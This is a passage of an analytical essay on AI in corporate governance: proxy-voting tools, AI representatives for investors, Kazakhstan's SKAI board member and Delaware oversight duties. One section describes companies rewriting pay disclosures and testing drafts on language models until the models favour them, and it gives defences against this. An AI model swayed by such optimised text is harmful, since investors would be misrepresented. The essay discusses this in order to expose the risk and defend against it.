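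It is harder to tell whether ISS's advice changes votes, since ISS may oppose pay packages that shareholders dislike anyway. In *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms* (2016), Nadya Malenko and Yao Shen addressed this problem by comparing companies just on either side of the numerical cutoffs ISS had used to decide which companies' pay to examine more closely. The two groups hardly differed, but the companies selected for closer examination were more likely to get a negative recommendation. Malenko and Shen estimated that a negative recommendation cut support for executive pay by about 25 percentage points.

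Cheap advice can also make voting outcomes worse. In *Proxy Advisory Firms* (2019), Andrey Malenko and Nadya Malenko modelled shareholders who can buy an adviser's recommendation or pay for their own research. A shareholder's vote matters only if it tips the result, so she will not spend much on getting it right. If she buys the recommendation instead of doing research, the result will not reflect what she would have found out.

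For example, three equal shareholders might each do their own research and be right 70% of the time, independently of one another. A majority of them is right 78.4% of the time, because the other two often outvote one person's mistake. An adviser then offers a cheaper recommendation that is right 75% of the time. Each shareholder becomes more accurate by following it, but all three are now right or wrong together, so the majority is right only 75% of the time. The adviser would improve the vote only if it were right more than 78.4% of the time. In the Malenkos' model, too, an adviser improves voting only if its information is accurate enough. But a very accurate adviser may charge so much that too few shareholders buy its recommendations.

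### What JPMorgan changed

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against "foreign-owned and politically-motivated" proxy advisers. A German exchange operator owns most of ISS, and Glass Lewis has Canadian owners. The order accused the advisers of using their power to promote political agendas, and told three federal agencies to consider new measures. These could include treating advisers as fiduciaries under pension law, which would oblige them to act in pension savers' interests. *JPMorgan's Split With Proxy Advisers* (Rourke Reed, 2026) notes that an appeals court ruling limits the SEC's power to regulate the advisers under its proxy rules.

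JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, had criticised the proxy advisers long before the order. In an internal memo in January, the bank called itself the first major investment firm to eliminate "any reliance" on them for American votes, according to The Daily Upside's *J.P. Morgan Asset Management Votes with Its Feet on Proxy Advisors*. It described Proxy IQ as a tool that collects and analyses data from more than 3,000 annual company meetings.

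JPMorgan's stewardship report gives a fuller account, though it doesn't use the name Proxy IQ. Investment and stewardship staff stopped seeing advisers' recommendations in the 2025 season, a year before the announcement. The firm then used AI to help assess American companies' filings, gather data and summarise research, and gave up the advisers' American research on 1 April 2026. It kept exceptions for conflicts of interest and for votes that rules require it to delegate. These exceptions are sensible, since a JPMorgan employee should not decide how a client's fund votes on JPMorgan's own directors, but they mean the memo's claim is too strong. The firm can also still use advisers' research for the roughly 7,000 meetings where it votes in other countries.

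JPMorgan says Proxy IQ provides data and summaries, but Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues write in *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, that it also gives portfolio managers recommendations. A portfolio manager who gets only a summary has to form her own view, though she may miss anything the summary leaves out. If she also gets a recommendation and has 16 minutes to decide, she can accept it without forming her own view.

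Portfolio managers sometimes disagree. JPMorgan's funds split their votes on 2,198 proposals in 2025, about 2% of the total, including those on executive pay at Goldman Sachs and BlackRock. On the other 98%, the managers may have agreed after discussion or applied the firm's common voting guidelines.

The best argument for Proxy IQ is that JPMorgan's votes no longer depend on the same advice as everyone else's. Rourke Reed expects results to vary more if other large managers follow. In the example of the three shareholders, independent research beat shared advice. The benefit would shrink if managers all built their tools on the same language model and fed it the same filings. Small managers may not be able to afford their own tool, and would then have to keep buying advice or vote less carefully.

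Torrenzano (2026), in *Jamie Dimon’s bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow*, objects that JPMorgan may be replacing the old gatekeepers with itself. JPMorgan has a narrower reach than ISS because it votes only its own clients' shares, while ISS advises many managers. But ISS publishes its voting policies and sells its reports to many investors, who can compare and criticise them, while Proxy IQ's summaries are internal. JPMorgan also lends to and advises many of the companies whose directors it votes on, and building the research tool in-house does not reduce that conflict of interest.

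Wells Fargo has also reduced its reliance on proxy advisers, according to Mondaq's *SEC And Large Banks Continue Pushback On Proxy Advisers After JPMorgan*. In *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting* (2026), a speech to New York lawyers, the SEC's Brian Daly urged managers not to assume that following an adviser's default is legally safe. He also reminded them that they need not vote when the cost exceeds the benefit to clients. For a small manager, not voting may be a better use of time than casting thousands of votes that nobody has considered.

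### The 2026 season

JPMorgan was already one of the managers most supportive of boards before it gave up the advisers' American research. In the year to June 2025 it voted for 97.6% of candidates in 14,729 American director elections, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Divergent Mandates* (2026). Of the 16 large managers compared, only Capital Group was more supportive. Across all countries and topics, JPMorgan opposed management on about 10.5% of proposals in 2025, and on 15% of those about pay. Continued high support for directors in 2026 would therefore not indicate that Proxy IQ had made it more lenient.

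Voting results across the market changed little in the first season after the announcement. Morningstar's *6 Charts on Sustainability and Governance Proxy-Voting Trends in 2026* describes a much less eventful year than JPMorgan's and Wells Fargo's moves had suggested. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2026 Proxy Season Review* (2026) reports that in the Russell 3000, an index of most listed American companies, 76% of votes on executive pay won at least 90% support, up from 72% a year earlier.

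ISS does not seem to have lost influence. *Staying Alive*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, found that the gap in shareholder support between S&P 500 proposals that ISS supported and those it opposed widened in many categories. Maister and Sparling's *2026 Say-on-Pay Results* reports that average support was 56.9% at large companies where ISS opposed the pay package.

But the gap can widen even if ISS has no more influence over shareholders than before. For example, ten disputed pay packages might include five that win 50% support and five that win 75%. If ISS opposes all ten, average support for the packages it opposes is 62.5%. If it opposes only the five with less support, the average falls to 50%, although no shareholder has changed her vote. ISS did oppose fewer pay packages at these companies in 2026 than in 2025, so this probably explains some of the change.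 All five pay packages that failed at S&P 500 companies included an unusually large share award, which shareholders could have objected to without any advice.

These figures don't separate out JPMorgan's votes, and any single manager has little effect on them. If a manager's clients own 2% of a company and the manager switches from opposing a pay package to supporting it, total support rises by only 2 percentage points.

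Comparing how asset managers voted on the same disputed proposals is more informative. In May 2026, shareholders of Welltower, a property company, cast 81% of their votes against an $821 million pay award for its chief executive. BlackRock, State Street and Fidelity opposed the award, while Vanguard and Goldman Sachs supported it. *The Accountability Gap* (Gaster, Falada and Weaver, 2026), an article published by an investor group that campaigns on executive pay, examined 27 pay proposals that failed that year. Vanguard supported 17 of the 25 it voted on, and Goldman Sachs supported 19 of 24.

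Comparing JPMorgan's votes in the same way, before and after it adopted Proxy IQ, would be a fair test of whether they changed. American funds must report their votes for the year to June by the end of August, so the reports due in August 2026 cover the tool's first season. These reports don't explain how each fund decided its votes, so judging the tool's influence would also require JPMorgan's internal records of what portfolio managers read and how often they disagreed with the tool. Clients learn of votes weeks or months after the meeting, too late to change them.

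### ExxonMobil's standing instruction

People who own shares directly can vote themselves, but many don't. In 2025 ExxonMobil began offering them a standing instruction to vote as its board recommends at every future meeting. They can apply it to all votes or exclude contested director elections and mergers, and they can cancel it or vote differently at any meeting. That September, the SEC's staff said they would not recommend action against the company for running the program, which Torrenzano describes as SEC approval.

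ExxonMobil's arrangement uses no AI, but it automates voting more completely than Proxy IQ does, because nobody has to look at the proposals. The company has a reasonable case for it. Fund managers have had default voting for years, and an individual who trusts the board may rather give a standing instruction than not vote. ExxonMobil also has an obvious interest in those votes. In 2021 a small hedge fund, Engine No. 1, won three seats on ExxonMobil's board with the support of large institutions.

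The main objection is that shareholders can give a standing instruction only to vote with the board. Those who agree with the board sign up once, while those who usually disagree have to fill in a ballot every year. Shareholders also give the instruction before they know what the proposals will be or how well the directors will perform.

A modest number of such instructions could change a close result. Suppose a company has 100 shares. Institutions hold 60 and vote all of them, while individuals hold 40 and vote only 10. A proposal that the board opposes gets 36 of the 70 votes, or 51%, and passes. If the owners of eight more shares sign up to follow the board, the proposal gets 36 of 78 votes, or 46%, and fails. Those owners might have backed the board anyway if they had voted, so the result could be more representative. It would be easier to trust if other standing instructions had been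 just as easy to choose.

Vanguard lets its fund investors pick from several voting policies, and the fund votes their portion of its shares accordingly. Vanguard (2026) reported in September that more than half a million investors were taking part, over six times as many as before, in funds with about $4 trillion in assets.

### An AI representative for each investor

A list of policies still forces investors to accept a package. Someone who supports most climate proposals, but not those aimed at the industry she works in, may find no policy that fits. Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, propose giving each investor in a fund a language model that learns her preferences and votes for her:

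1. The investor answers questions about her background, values and views on particular issues, and explains her reasons.
2. For each proposal, the model estimates the probability that she would vote yes. Developers can put her answers in the model's instructions or train the model further on them.
3. The fund weights each estimate by the investor's share of its money and adds them up.

The estimated support for a proposal is

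support = sum of (investor's share of the fund × probability that she votes yes)

The fund can use the probabilities as they are, or first round each one to a yes or a no. With three investors, this choice can reverse the result:

| Investor | Share of the fund | Probability of a yes | Support without rounding | Support with rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40% | 90% | 36.00% | 40% |
| Ben | 35% | 45% | 15.75% | 0% |
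| Carla | 25% | 40% | 10.00% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 61.75% | 40% |

The fund could then split its votes in these proportions or cast them all with the majority. If it follows the majority, rounding changes its vote from yes to no. The manager running the system would probably choose such a setting, and few investors would notice it.

The proposal's main attraction is that it requires little effort from investors. Only 2% of those eligible joined Vanguard's pilot program, and hardly anyone will study hundreds of ballot items a year. Fulay and colleagues want the representative to report each vote with its reasons, so that the investor can correct it. They suggest checking accuracy by asking investors to vote on real proposals and comparing their votes with the model's predictions, but they have not yet run this test.

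They also hope that a representative could eventually vote as the investor would if she had the time and knowledge to study the issue. This would be much harder to check, because if the model votes against her stated view, she cannot easily tell whether it has predicted what she would have concluded after studying the issue or has misunderstood her. The model's explanation would not settle the question, because a language model can also write a convincing justification for a mistake.

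Fulay and colleagues acknowledge several other risks. Models predict some groups' opinions less accurately than others', so some investors would be misrepresented more often. Investors might stop paying attention, and it is unclear who would be legally responsible for a vote that misrepresented them. Many representatives running on one model could also make the same mistake at once, much as investors who share Aladdin's risk estimates could all react to the same error.

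The economists Luigi Zingales and Oliver Hart and the political theorist Hélène Landemore propose that a fund instead convene an assembly of about 150 randomly chosen investors to hear from experts, debate the trade-offs and write voting guidelines for its manager. Members could change one another's minds, whereas the AI representatives only add up separate opinions. But an assembly takes up its members' time, and millions of other investors would have no say in its guidelines. Landemore also co-wrote Fulay's paper, which presents AI representatives as a possible complement to assemblies.

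### Filings written for machines

Companies have a reason to write for the software that reads their filings. Sean Cao, Wei Jiang, Baozhong Yang and Alan Zhang studied this in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (2023), using records of how often automated programs downloaded filings from the SEC's website. Companies that could expect more machine readers produced filings that were easier for software to process.

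Companies also changed their vocabulary. In 2011 two finance researchers, Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald, published a list of words that are negative in a financial context, and investors began using it in software that measures the tone of a filing. Companies with many machine readers then used fewer of the listed words relative to negative words from an older, general-purpose list. This is good evidence that they were responding to the software, because human readers would have disliked both kinds of word.

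Swapping one word for another is less likely to mislead a language model, because its output depends on context. But before publishing its proxy statement, a company could test its explanation of the chief executive's pay on several commercial models and rewrite it until they were more likely to vote in favour, without changing the pay itself. Companies have always lobbied proxy advisers, but they could not try out 50 drafts on one in an afternoon. Braswell and colleagues already suggest that companies use AI to predict votes, and advise them to stay close to investors "and their AI".

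An investor can make this harder by keeping its model's instructions private and taking pay figures from the standard tables instead of the company's account of them. It can also have someone read a random sample of the filings that the software did not flag as unusual.

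## Samruk-Kazyna's SKAI: an AI system with a seat on the board

In September 2025 Kazakhstan's government elected an AI system, SKAI, to the board of Samruk-Kazyna, the country's sovereign wealth fund. Unlike JPMorgan's software, which helps fund managers vote on human directors, SKAI is itself a director. The fund owns the state's stakes in oil, mining, railway, electricity and telecommunications companies, and had $96 billion in assets by December 2026 (Kemelova, 2026, *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna*). The government is its only shareholder, and the prime minister chairs its board.

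### What the fund announced

Samruk-Kazyna presented SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) to President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev at a technology forum on 2 October 2025. The fund's announcement, *First in the Region* (2025), describes SKAI as Central Asia's first "digital independent member" of a board, with voting rights. The fund gave it regulations, the board's decisions since 2008 and other internal documents. SKAI runs on a supercomputer at Kazakhtelecom, a company in the fund's portfolio.

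SKAI runs on Alem LLM, a language model that Kazakhstan created in partnership with Kai-Fu Lee, the head of the AI company 01.AI, according to Marabai in *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* Developers can adapt such a model to an archive by training it further on the documents, so that its answers come to resemble them, or by leaving it unchanged and having a search tool supply the relevant passages for each question. The fund has mentioned both "uploading" documents and "training" but hasn't explained what it did.

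An archive of past decisions is a useful record for a board whose members change, but a poor guide to good judgment. Suppose earlier boards approved 95 of 100 proposals, and five of those approvals turned out to be expensive mistakes. A system that approves everything would match the boards' decisions 95% of the time and repeat all five mistakes. To do better, it would need data on how the projects turned out.

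SKAI first took part in a meeting on 17 October. Samruk-Kazyna's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025) describes its contribution as a report on the fund's purchases from Kazakh producers, which had risen by 75% in a year to 721 billion tenge. The press release gives 414 contracts with 516 producers for the previous year. At least one of those numbers is probably wrong, since there would be fewer contracts than producers, but the mistake may be in the press release and not in SKAI's output. Neither the press release nor the government's own account mentions a vote.

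### Can its vote change a result?

*Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) reports that Nurlan Zhakupov, then the fund's chief executive, said SKAI "voted on all the items" at that first meeting. At a government briefing in January 2026, Ablaikhan Ospanov, the fund's managing director for digitalisation, said SKAI had taken part in six meetings, each with three to seven items, according to the Kazakh news site BAQ.KZ (*SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"*, 2026). SKAI produced a written opinion on each item and, like the other directors, voted "for" on practically all of them.

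Those six meetings therefore covered between 18 and 42 items. The *Board of Directors and its Committees* section of Samruk-Kazyna's annual report confirms that SKAI attended six of the seven meetings held after its election, but it does not give any director's votes by item. The public therefore has only officials' statements about how SKAI voted, and cannot tell which items were the exceptions.

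In October 2025, the board had seven votes, six held by human members and one by SKAI. SKAI's vote could decide a question only if the human members split three to three. This board nearly always agrees. If each human member independently votes yes 95% of the time, a tie occurs about once in 470 votes. The board considered 79 matters in 2025, so at that rate SKAI would cast a deciding vote about once every six years. If each human member were instead equally likely to vote yes or no, 31% of votes would be ties.

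The board gained a seventh human member in December. If all seven people vote, they cannot tie, so SKAI's vote can at most turn a 4–3 result into a 4–4 tie. The prime minister chairs the board, and on many boards the chair settles a tie.

A system can influence a board without casting a deciding vote. As with the landlords who accepted RealPage's rents, the directors' agreement with SKAI does not show whether they followed its opinion or would have voted the same way without it. The board held 16 of its 21 meetings in 2025 by absentee vote, so a written opinion could influence directors more than it would in a live discussion. The fund could learn a lot about SKAI's influence by recording its opinion and each director's provisional view separately, before either could affect the other.

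### A director and a set of office tools

Official descriptions of SKAI became less consistent in 2026. The annual report includes it in the attendance table but not in the directors' profiles. The fund's sustainability report lists it as one of eight board members, but the report's section *Board of Directors* counts only four independent directors, all human, although the fund had introduced SKAI as an independent member. In December 2025, the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange counted eight "people" on the board, a total that is correct only if SKAI is included.

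The national railway company, which Samruk-Kazyna owns, prepared to list its shares in 2026. The chapter *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder* in its draft prospectus describes SKAI most carefully, as an "additional member on a pilot basis" that the government appointed to improve transparency and decision-making.

The name SKAI also covers more than the system with the board seat. Samruk-Kazyna's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool* describes a platform that the board has used since September 2025, alongside more than 35 AI agents for work such as procurement, finance, legal support and personnel. The fund is combining these agents into a "SKAI Assistant" and wants up to 70% of decisions to have AI support within two years. Another part, SKAI Data, shows production and financial figures from the fund's companies as they come in, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan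 Actively Introduces AI Solutions into Production Processes*.

A live feed of production figures could help the board by letting directors check what managers tell them. But if managers use SKAI's tools to prepare a proposal and SKAI then gives the board an opinion on it, an error in the shared data could affect both the proposal and the opinion.

### Who may be a director

The appointment probably has no legal effect. The Kazakhstan Association of Minority Shareholders (QAMS) asked the country's financial regulator about it and published the reply. *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО*, a January 2026 report by the Russian state news agency TASS, quotes the regulator as saying that Article 54(1) of the law on joint-stock companies allows only natural persons (human beings) to sit on a board. The rule is mandatory and applies to every joint-stock company,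 including state-owned ones.

The regulator added that an independent director must have professional judgment and personal responsibility, and that the fund's governance code has no provisions on AI. Its reply is not a court judgment, and QAMS has also asked the Prosecutor General for a legal assessment, but the rule as quoted is hard to dispute. As of November 2026, SKAI was still on the board.

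Delaware has the same rule. British law is a little looser. The Companies Act 2006 requires at least one director to be an individual, so a company can fill another seat (Bana and Julka, 2026, *The rise of AI board members*). SKAI is software, not a company, so it could not be a director in Britain either. A company that ran SKAI might qualify, but that company would then be the director and answer for the votes.

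If SKAI is not a director, the board should not count its vote. If a resolution passes by four votes to three with SKAI in the majority, removing SKAI's vote leaves a tie, so the resolution has no majority and is open to challenge. If all six human directors voted in favour, removing SKAI's vote does not change the outcome. In law, SKAI's opinions are advice, and the human directors remain responsible for how they use it, including any duty to supervise the system.

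Delaware may create a new legal entity for companies run by software. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, July 2026) sets out a plan for an "artificial intelligence company", which an AI agent would direct and which could own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* reports that each company would have one member, a person or an organisation, who must give it enough capital. A member who failed to do so, or who used the company for fraud, would lose limited liability. The companies could operate only in a supervised trial.

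An AI agent has no money of its own to pay the people it harms. The plan deals with this real difficulty by making a person or an organisation responsible for the capital. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, would run the scheme, and that Norm Ai, the AI company John Nay runs, is building it.

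### VITAL and Aiden Insight

Companies have announced AI board members before. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong venture capital firm, said it had appointed VITAL, a program that assessed biotechnology investments against more than 50 risk measures. Fergana News, a Central Asian news site, reports that VITAL could vote on investment decisions alongside the board's other members. A director's role is much broader and also includes choosing the chief executive, approving accounts and overseeing the whole business. Bana and Julka repeat a claim that VITAL helped save the firm from financial collapse. The claim is hard to check because nobody knows which investments the partners would have made without VITAL.

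International Holding Company, an Abu Dhabi conglomerate, avoided the legal problem in February 2024 by making its system, Aiden Insight, an observer without a vote. The company said the system would analyse data continuously, assess risks and support strategic planning. A 2025 version added tools for looking up financial figures and analysing everything the company owns. A board can ignore advice from either Aiden Insight or SKAI, but the title of observer does not suggest that the software shares responsibility for the result.

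### Who controls an artificial director?

The legal scholar Zhaoyi Li made the best-known case for artificial directors in *Artificial Fiduciaries* (2024). Heminway explains in a review of the article, *Bots as Corporate Directors?* (2026), that Li wants AI systems to serve as independent directors but remain a minority on the board. Human independent directors are often less independent than they look, because they may be friends of the chief executive, enjoy the fees, or want to avoid an argument. Software has no career to protect, and Li thinks it could reduce these problems if the people who build it are impartial and train it on data from varied sources.

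Li accepts that legislatures would first have to drop the requirement that directors be natural persons, set a minimum number of human directors, and decide on terms of office and voting rights for artificial directors. Shareholders would also need a right to sue them. Heminway, a law professor, finds Li's article valuable but is not persuaded that boards should appoint artificial directors.

Luca Enriques and Dirk Zetzsche had already raised the main objection in *Corporate Technologies and the Tech Nirvana Fallacy* (2020). People choose the software, decide what data it receives and set its goals. If managers make those choices, their conflict of interest remains even though the system looks neutral. The fallacy in the title is comparing flawed human boards with imaginary perfect machines.

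This can happen without anyone tampering with the software. Suppose a chief executive tries five systems on 40 old proposals. The strictest rejects 12 of them and the most lenient rejects two. She recommends the most lenient one, perhaps sincerely believing that it understands the business best. Although the supplier designed it honestly and it applies the same standard to every proposal, she has chosen a system that will rarely oppose her on the board.

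She has a similar choice in the wording of its instructions. A system told to support projects that earn at least 10% a year will oppose a factory likely to earn 6%, but one told to support projects that "advance the company's long-term strategy" may well approve it.

Human directors also owe their seats to someone, so biased selection is not a new problem. But a person can change her mind after her appointment, question a manager in private, resign in protest or go to a regulator. Unlike an AI system, she can also lose her reputation or her savings if she behaves badly.

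But an auditor can test software in ways no human director would tolerate. He can run the same proposal through it 100 times, changing only the supplier's name, to see whether the answer changes. He can also feed it proposals known to be bad and count how many it approves. These tests would make an artificial director more trustworthy if someone independent of management ran them, chose the system and controlled its settings. Li's proposal depends heavily on such arrangements, so both sides of the debate need to know who controls the settings.

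### A board with one shareholder

At Samruk-Kazyna, nearly everyone who controls part of SKAI either answers to the government or works for a business that the board supervises.

| Part of SKAI | Who controls it | Relation to the board |
|---|---|---|
| Its seat | The government, as sole shareholder | Appoints and removes directors |
| The language model | The Ministry of Artificial Intelligence | Part of the same government |
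| The computers | Kazakhtelecom | A company in the fund's portfolio |
| The documents and daily operation | The fund's own staff | Work under executives whom the board supervises |

Vyacheslav Polovinko, a media analyst, made a similar criticism when the fund announced SKAI. He told Fergana News that people will write the system's prompts and the public will never learn what those prompts contain.

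This is partly an advantage for the government as an owner. A shareholder is entitled to a board that serves its interests, and a system that the state configured could monitor the fund's managers on its behalf. But the government did not need an extra vote to get its way, because the prime minister already chairs the board and the government can dismiss any director or the chief executive. It may lack reliable information about a very large group of companies, and SKAI could supply that without a board seat.

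The conflict of interest matters more if the fund's executives control the settings, because they could influence a member of the board that assesses their work. The conflict also matters to Kazakhstan's citizens, who ultimately own the fund's assets but cannot vote on its directors, and to outside shareholders in some of its companies. An "independent" director that the state configures gives neither group extra protection.

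Procurement is a good example. In December 2026 Tokayev complained that Samruk-Kazyna writes its own purchasing rules, does the buying and checks its own compliance, which he called a clear conflict of interest. Kemelova reports that 57% of the fund's purchases without competition were deals between companies in the group. SKAI's report to its first meeting was about purchases from Kazakh producers, but the official account gives only their volume and growth. A director who wanted to test the system would have asked how many of the 7,227 contracts had more than one bidder.

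Tokayev also criticised ineffective boards and called for a reform of the fund. On the same day, the government appointed a new chief executive, Zhenis Kassymbek. When the government removes a director, the stock exchange publishes a notice. It did so on 29 September 2025, four days after the government removed an aide to the president from the board. But someone could change how SKAI votes by changing its instructions between meetings, without any such notice.

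### What directors use AI for

Most boards that use AI don't let it vote. Joanne McEnteggart, whose firm IQ-EQ administers about 30,000 board meetings a year, told Birchall that they mostly use it to summarise papers and tidy up minutes. At one company that often buys others, a director uses it to generate arguments against every deal, and one chief executive has it play the role of an activist investor. Other directors rehearse difficult meetings with digital imitations of their colleagues. In April 2026, Lloyds Banking Group became the first FTSE 100 company to acknowledge that its board uses an AI agent to plan agendas and analyse issues before meetings.

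Arguing against a deal is a sensible job for software, because nobody has to risk a friendship to do it and the directors can judge the arguments for themselves. Summaries are riskier, because if management's paper leaves out a cost overrun, the summary will too. Comparing the paper with those of the previous two years is more likely to help, since it may show that a completion date has slipped three times.

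Researchers tried AI in the executive meetings of Giesswein, an Austrian company. According to Bana and Julka, it led the executives to consider alternatives they might otherwise have missed. Its main benefit was to interrupt fixed ways of thinking and slow the discussion to give people time to reflect. It worked only when the executives questioned its output. The study covered one company's managers and the quality of their discussions, so it is weak evidence about whether AI would help a board make better decisions.

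A stronger experiment would give human boards and AI systems the same papers from real decisions whose results are now known. The decisions would have to be obscure or recent enough that their results were not in the model's training data, or it could recall what happened. The experiment would still test only part of a board's job, because papers from a finished case cannot reproduce the work of getting information out of a reluctant chief executive or, occasionally, dismissing her.

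In a Board Intelligence survey of more than 400 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs, 49% of directors said their board was reviewing which decisions people should continue to make. Board Intelligence sells AI software to boards, so it has an interest in the subject. Its chief executive, Pippa Begg, expects AI to interrupt meetings one day to disagree with the directors, but she told Birchall that giving it a formal legal vote would be "a dangerous leap".

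## Delaware's duty of oversight applied to automated decisions

A Delaware company cannot give software a board seat the way Samruk-Kazyna did, but its directors must still supervise the software it uses. Delaware judges developed the directors' duty of oversight in cases about doctors' fees, ice cream and aircraft, and shareholders would have to rely on those cases if an automated system harmed their company.

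### From doctors' fees to ice cream

Caremark, a health-care company with about 7,000 employees, paid doctors for consulting and research, and some of those doctors sent it patients. American law forbids paying for referrals of patients in the government's health programs. The company pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million in total. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to supervise the staff. The judge, Allen (1996), considered the claim extremely weak in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*. Lawyers had told the directors that the contracts were legal, and an outside auditor had found no material weakness in the company's controls.

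In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors with no cause for suspicion need not set up a "system of espionage" to find wrongdoing. Allen read that ruling narrowly. His opinion mattered to other boards because it required directors to try in good faith to ensure that timely and accurate information reaches senior managers and the board. Directors can decide how detailed the information should be, and they are liable only for a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight. Allen thought that making liability hard to prove probably helped shareholders, because an easier test would discourage qualified people from joining boards.

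The Delaware Supreme Court's *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) adopted this test and upheld the dismissal of a suit against 15 present and former directors of a banking company. Directors can breach the duty in two ways:

- **Missing system:** they "utterly failed" to set up any reporting system or controls.
- **Ignored warnings:** they set up a system but consciously failed to monitor it, and so did not learn of problems that needed their attention.

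Both require bad faith, which counts as disloyalty to the company. *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026), a guide for boards by the law firm Akin, explains that this matters because a company's charter can excuse its directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty.

Shareholders had a rare success with Blue Bell, one of the largest American ice cream makers. In 2015 an outbreak of listeria, a dangerous bacterium, forced the company to recall all its products, stop production at every plant and lay off more than a third of its staff. Sullivan & Cromwell (2019) report that investigators linked the contamination to three deaths. According to Willkie (2019), Blue Bell's board had no food safety committee, and managers decided whether to mention the subject to the directors.

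In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholders' suit to proceed. According to JD Supra's summary, the court reasoned that a board cannot leave reporting to managers' discretion when legal compliance is "essential and mission critical" to the business.

### Boeing's flight-control software

The most relevant case for automated decisions is *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021), which concerns the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner whose large engines tended to push its nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down. The court had to accept the shareholders' specific allegations as true when deciding whether their suit could proceed, so the following account has not been tested at trial.

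MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle at which the aircraft met the air. Such sensors were known to be fragile, and the American aviation regulator had received reports of more than 216 incidents involving them between 2004 and 2019. If the sensor wrongly showed too steep an angle, MCAS pushed the nose down, and could do so repeatedly. Boeing's analysts found that a failure could be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, but they assumed that pilots would respond within four. The pilots' manuals did not describe MCAS, so pilots could not reliably override it.

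Some Boeing engineers had doubts about MCAS, and one asked in 2015 whether it was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. But the company's internal safety body reported to middle managers and had no link to the board. No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and management's regular reports to the directors did not cover it. According to three people at the 2011 meeting where the directors approved the aircraft, no director asked how larger engines would affect safety.

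On 29 October 2018 a 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed and killed all 189 people on board. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, first wrote to the board about the crash a week later, in a half-page email that did not mention MCAS. When the Wall Street Journal reported that Boeing had withheld information about MCAS, he told the directors that the article was "categorically false". A second 737 MAX crashed in March 2019.

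Zurn allowed the claim against the directors to proceed on both grounds, that they had no system for learning about aircraft safety before the first crash and that they failed to treat the crash as a warning afterwards. The parties settled two months later for $237.5 million, which insurers paid to Boeing. The settlement was about 1% of the crashes' cost to Boeing, which the company estimated at $22.5 billion or more by 2020.

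The shareholders' case rested on the lack of any way for an engineer's worry about MCAS to reach the board, so they did not need to prove that the directors should have understood the system.

### The officers who run the software

Directors rarely know as much about an automated system as the executives in charge of it. In *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023), the Delaware Court of Chancery held that executives, like directors, owe a duty of oversight. Goodwin (2023) describes the January ruling as the first in Delaware to hold this expressly. The case concerned sexual harassment at the restaurant chain, and the defendants included its former head of human resources, David Fairhurst.

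An officer's duty covers the part of the business she runs. A head of pricing would therefore have to try to learn about serious problems with the pricing software and report them to her superiors. At AXA Rosenberg, the founder told staff to keep quiet about a coding error. If the company had been a Delaware corporation, such a duty would have applied to the person who had the information.

Shareholders will still find the duty of oversight hard to enforce. In March 2023 the judge dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors. He then also dismissed the claim against Fairhurst, because it belonged to the company and the shareholders had not shown that the board was unfit to decide whether to bring it (Duane Morris, 2023). Zurn had dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers for the same reason.

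### Why shareholders usually lose

In every derivative suit, shareholders must either ask the board to sue or show, with specific facts, that at least half of the directors could not consider the request impartially. Directors who face a substantial likelihood of personal liability are not impartial. In an oversight case, shareholders therefore need strong evidence of bad faith before they can use the court's powers to obtain evidence from the company.

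Bad faith is a state of mind, and a poor reporting system does not prove it. Suppose a lender's board receives a two-page annual report on the software that decides its loans, and the report does not mention that the software is unlawfully refusing applicants. The directors may have been careless to accept so little information, but they breached their duty of oversight only if they knew they were neglecting it.

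The best early evidence usually comes from the company's own records, which Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law allows shareholders to inspect for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. Weil (2021) notes that the court in the Boeing case drew conclusions from what the records did not contain. If the records a company hands over contain nothing to clear the directors, a judge can infer that no such evidence exists.

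In March 2025 Delaware narrowed this right. Shareholders can now generally obtain only formal records, including board minutes, papers directors received in connection with a board action, and recent annual accounts. They must describe their purpose and the records they want with reasonable particularity. To get anything else, such as emails between executives, they must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are essential.

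The change weakens claims that a board ignored warnings more than claims that it had no reporting system, since minutes that never mention a subject are still good evidence for the second kind of claim. For example, shareholders might now be unable to obtain Muilenburg's first email about the Lion Air crash, because the board took no action in connection with it. At a company with automated pricing, the record of who changed the software, the number of overrides and the engineers' complaints would usually stay private unless someone had put them in a board paper.

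Asking for fewer papers, as directors may be tempted to do, would be risky because a board with no papers on a critical subject looks much like Blue Bell's.

### What a board would need to know

Suppose a lender's software decides 100,000 loan applications a year and approves 62% of them. The lender's directors see the overall approval rate every quarter. The software approves 65% of the 80,000 applications from one group of people and 50% of the 20,000 from another. After an update, it approves 67.5% and 40%. It still approves 62,000 loans in total, so the directors' report looks the same, although 2,000 fewer people in the smaller group get a loan.

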